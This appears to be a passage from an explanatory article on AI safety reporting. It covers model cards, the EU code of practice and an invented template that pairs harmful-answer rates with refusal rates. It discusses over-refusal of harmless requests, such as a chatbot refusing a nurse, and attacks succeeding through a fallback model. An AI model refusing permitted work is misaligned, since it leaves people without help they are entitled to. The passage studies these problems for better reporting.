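Readers can do some useful checks without access to a model. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' model cards into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence and find gaps in the reporting. The comparison can show that a developer has stopped publishing a figure, but not whether the published figures are right.

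Official rules cover only part of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assess severe risks, report on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, and bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The chapter is about large-scale dangers, so it is poorly suited to measuring how often a chatbot refuses to help a nurse. The full reports go to the AI Office, so the public still depends largely on what developers choose to put in their cards. This is only a summary of the code, and a developer preparing a report should work from the current text. UK AISI's manual for its testing program gives practical instructions for recording refusals and fallbacks.

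### A reporting template

Developers publish some of the paired results that readers need. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, Anthropic put both models' capability scores in one table. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) highlights a gap of 5.1 points between them on the programming test Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic attributes this gap to the cybersecurity filters. paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests came through the fallback model, so a safety figure for the model alone would have missed them.

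Both figures in each row of the template below describe the same system. The numbers are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone: version, date, system prompt | 34 harmful answers to 2,000: 1.7% (1.2–2.4%) | 6 refusals of 6,000: 0.10% (0.05–0.22%) |
| Deployed system: the same, plus filters and fallback model | 4 harmful answers to 2,000: 0.2% (0.1–0.5%) | 48 of 6,000 refused or diverted: 0.8% (0.6–1.1%) |
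| Worst subject, deployed system | Illegal drugs: 3 of 100 | Virology: 30 of 150 |
| Previous release on the same test, deployed system | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Source of the prompts | Outside experts | Outside experts, in the same subjects |
| Judge | Agreed with people on 94% of 300 answers | Agreed with people on 98% of 300 answers |
| Use of the test in development | None | None |
| Versions that took the test | 1 | 1 |
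| Production traffic, deployed system | Harmful answers found in a review of 10,000 answers: 0 | 0.3% of all requests refused or diverted, about 80% of them harmless |

If a test influenced the model, the developer should say how and report a result from a held-out test beside the original test's result. In this invented case, the filters prevented 30 harmful answers in the test and caused 42 additional harmless requests to be refused or diverted. That ratio would be much less favourable in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare, so the last row has to come from real traffic.
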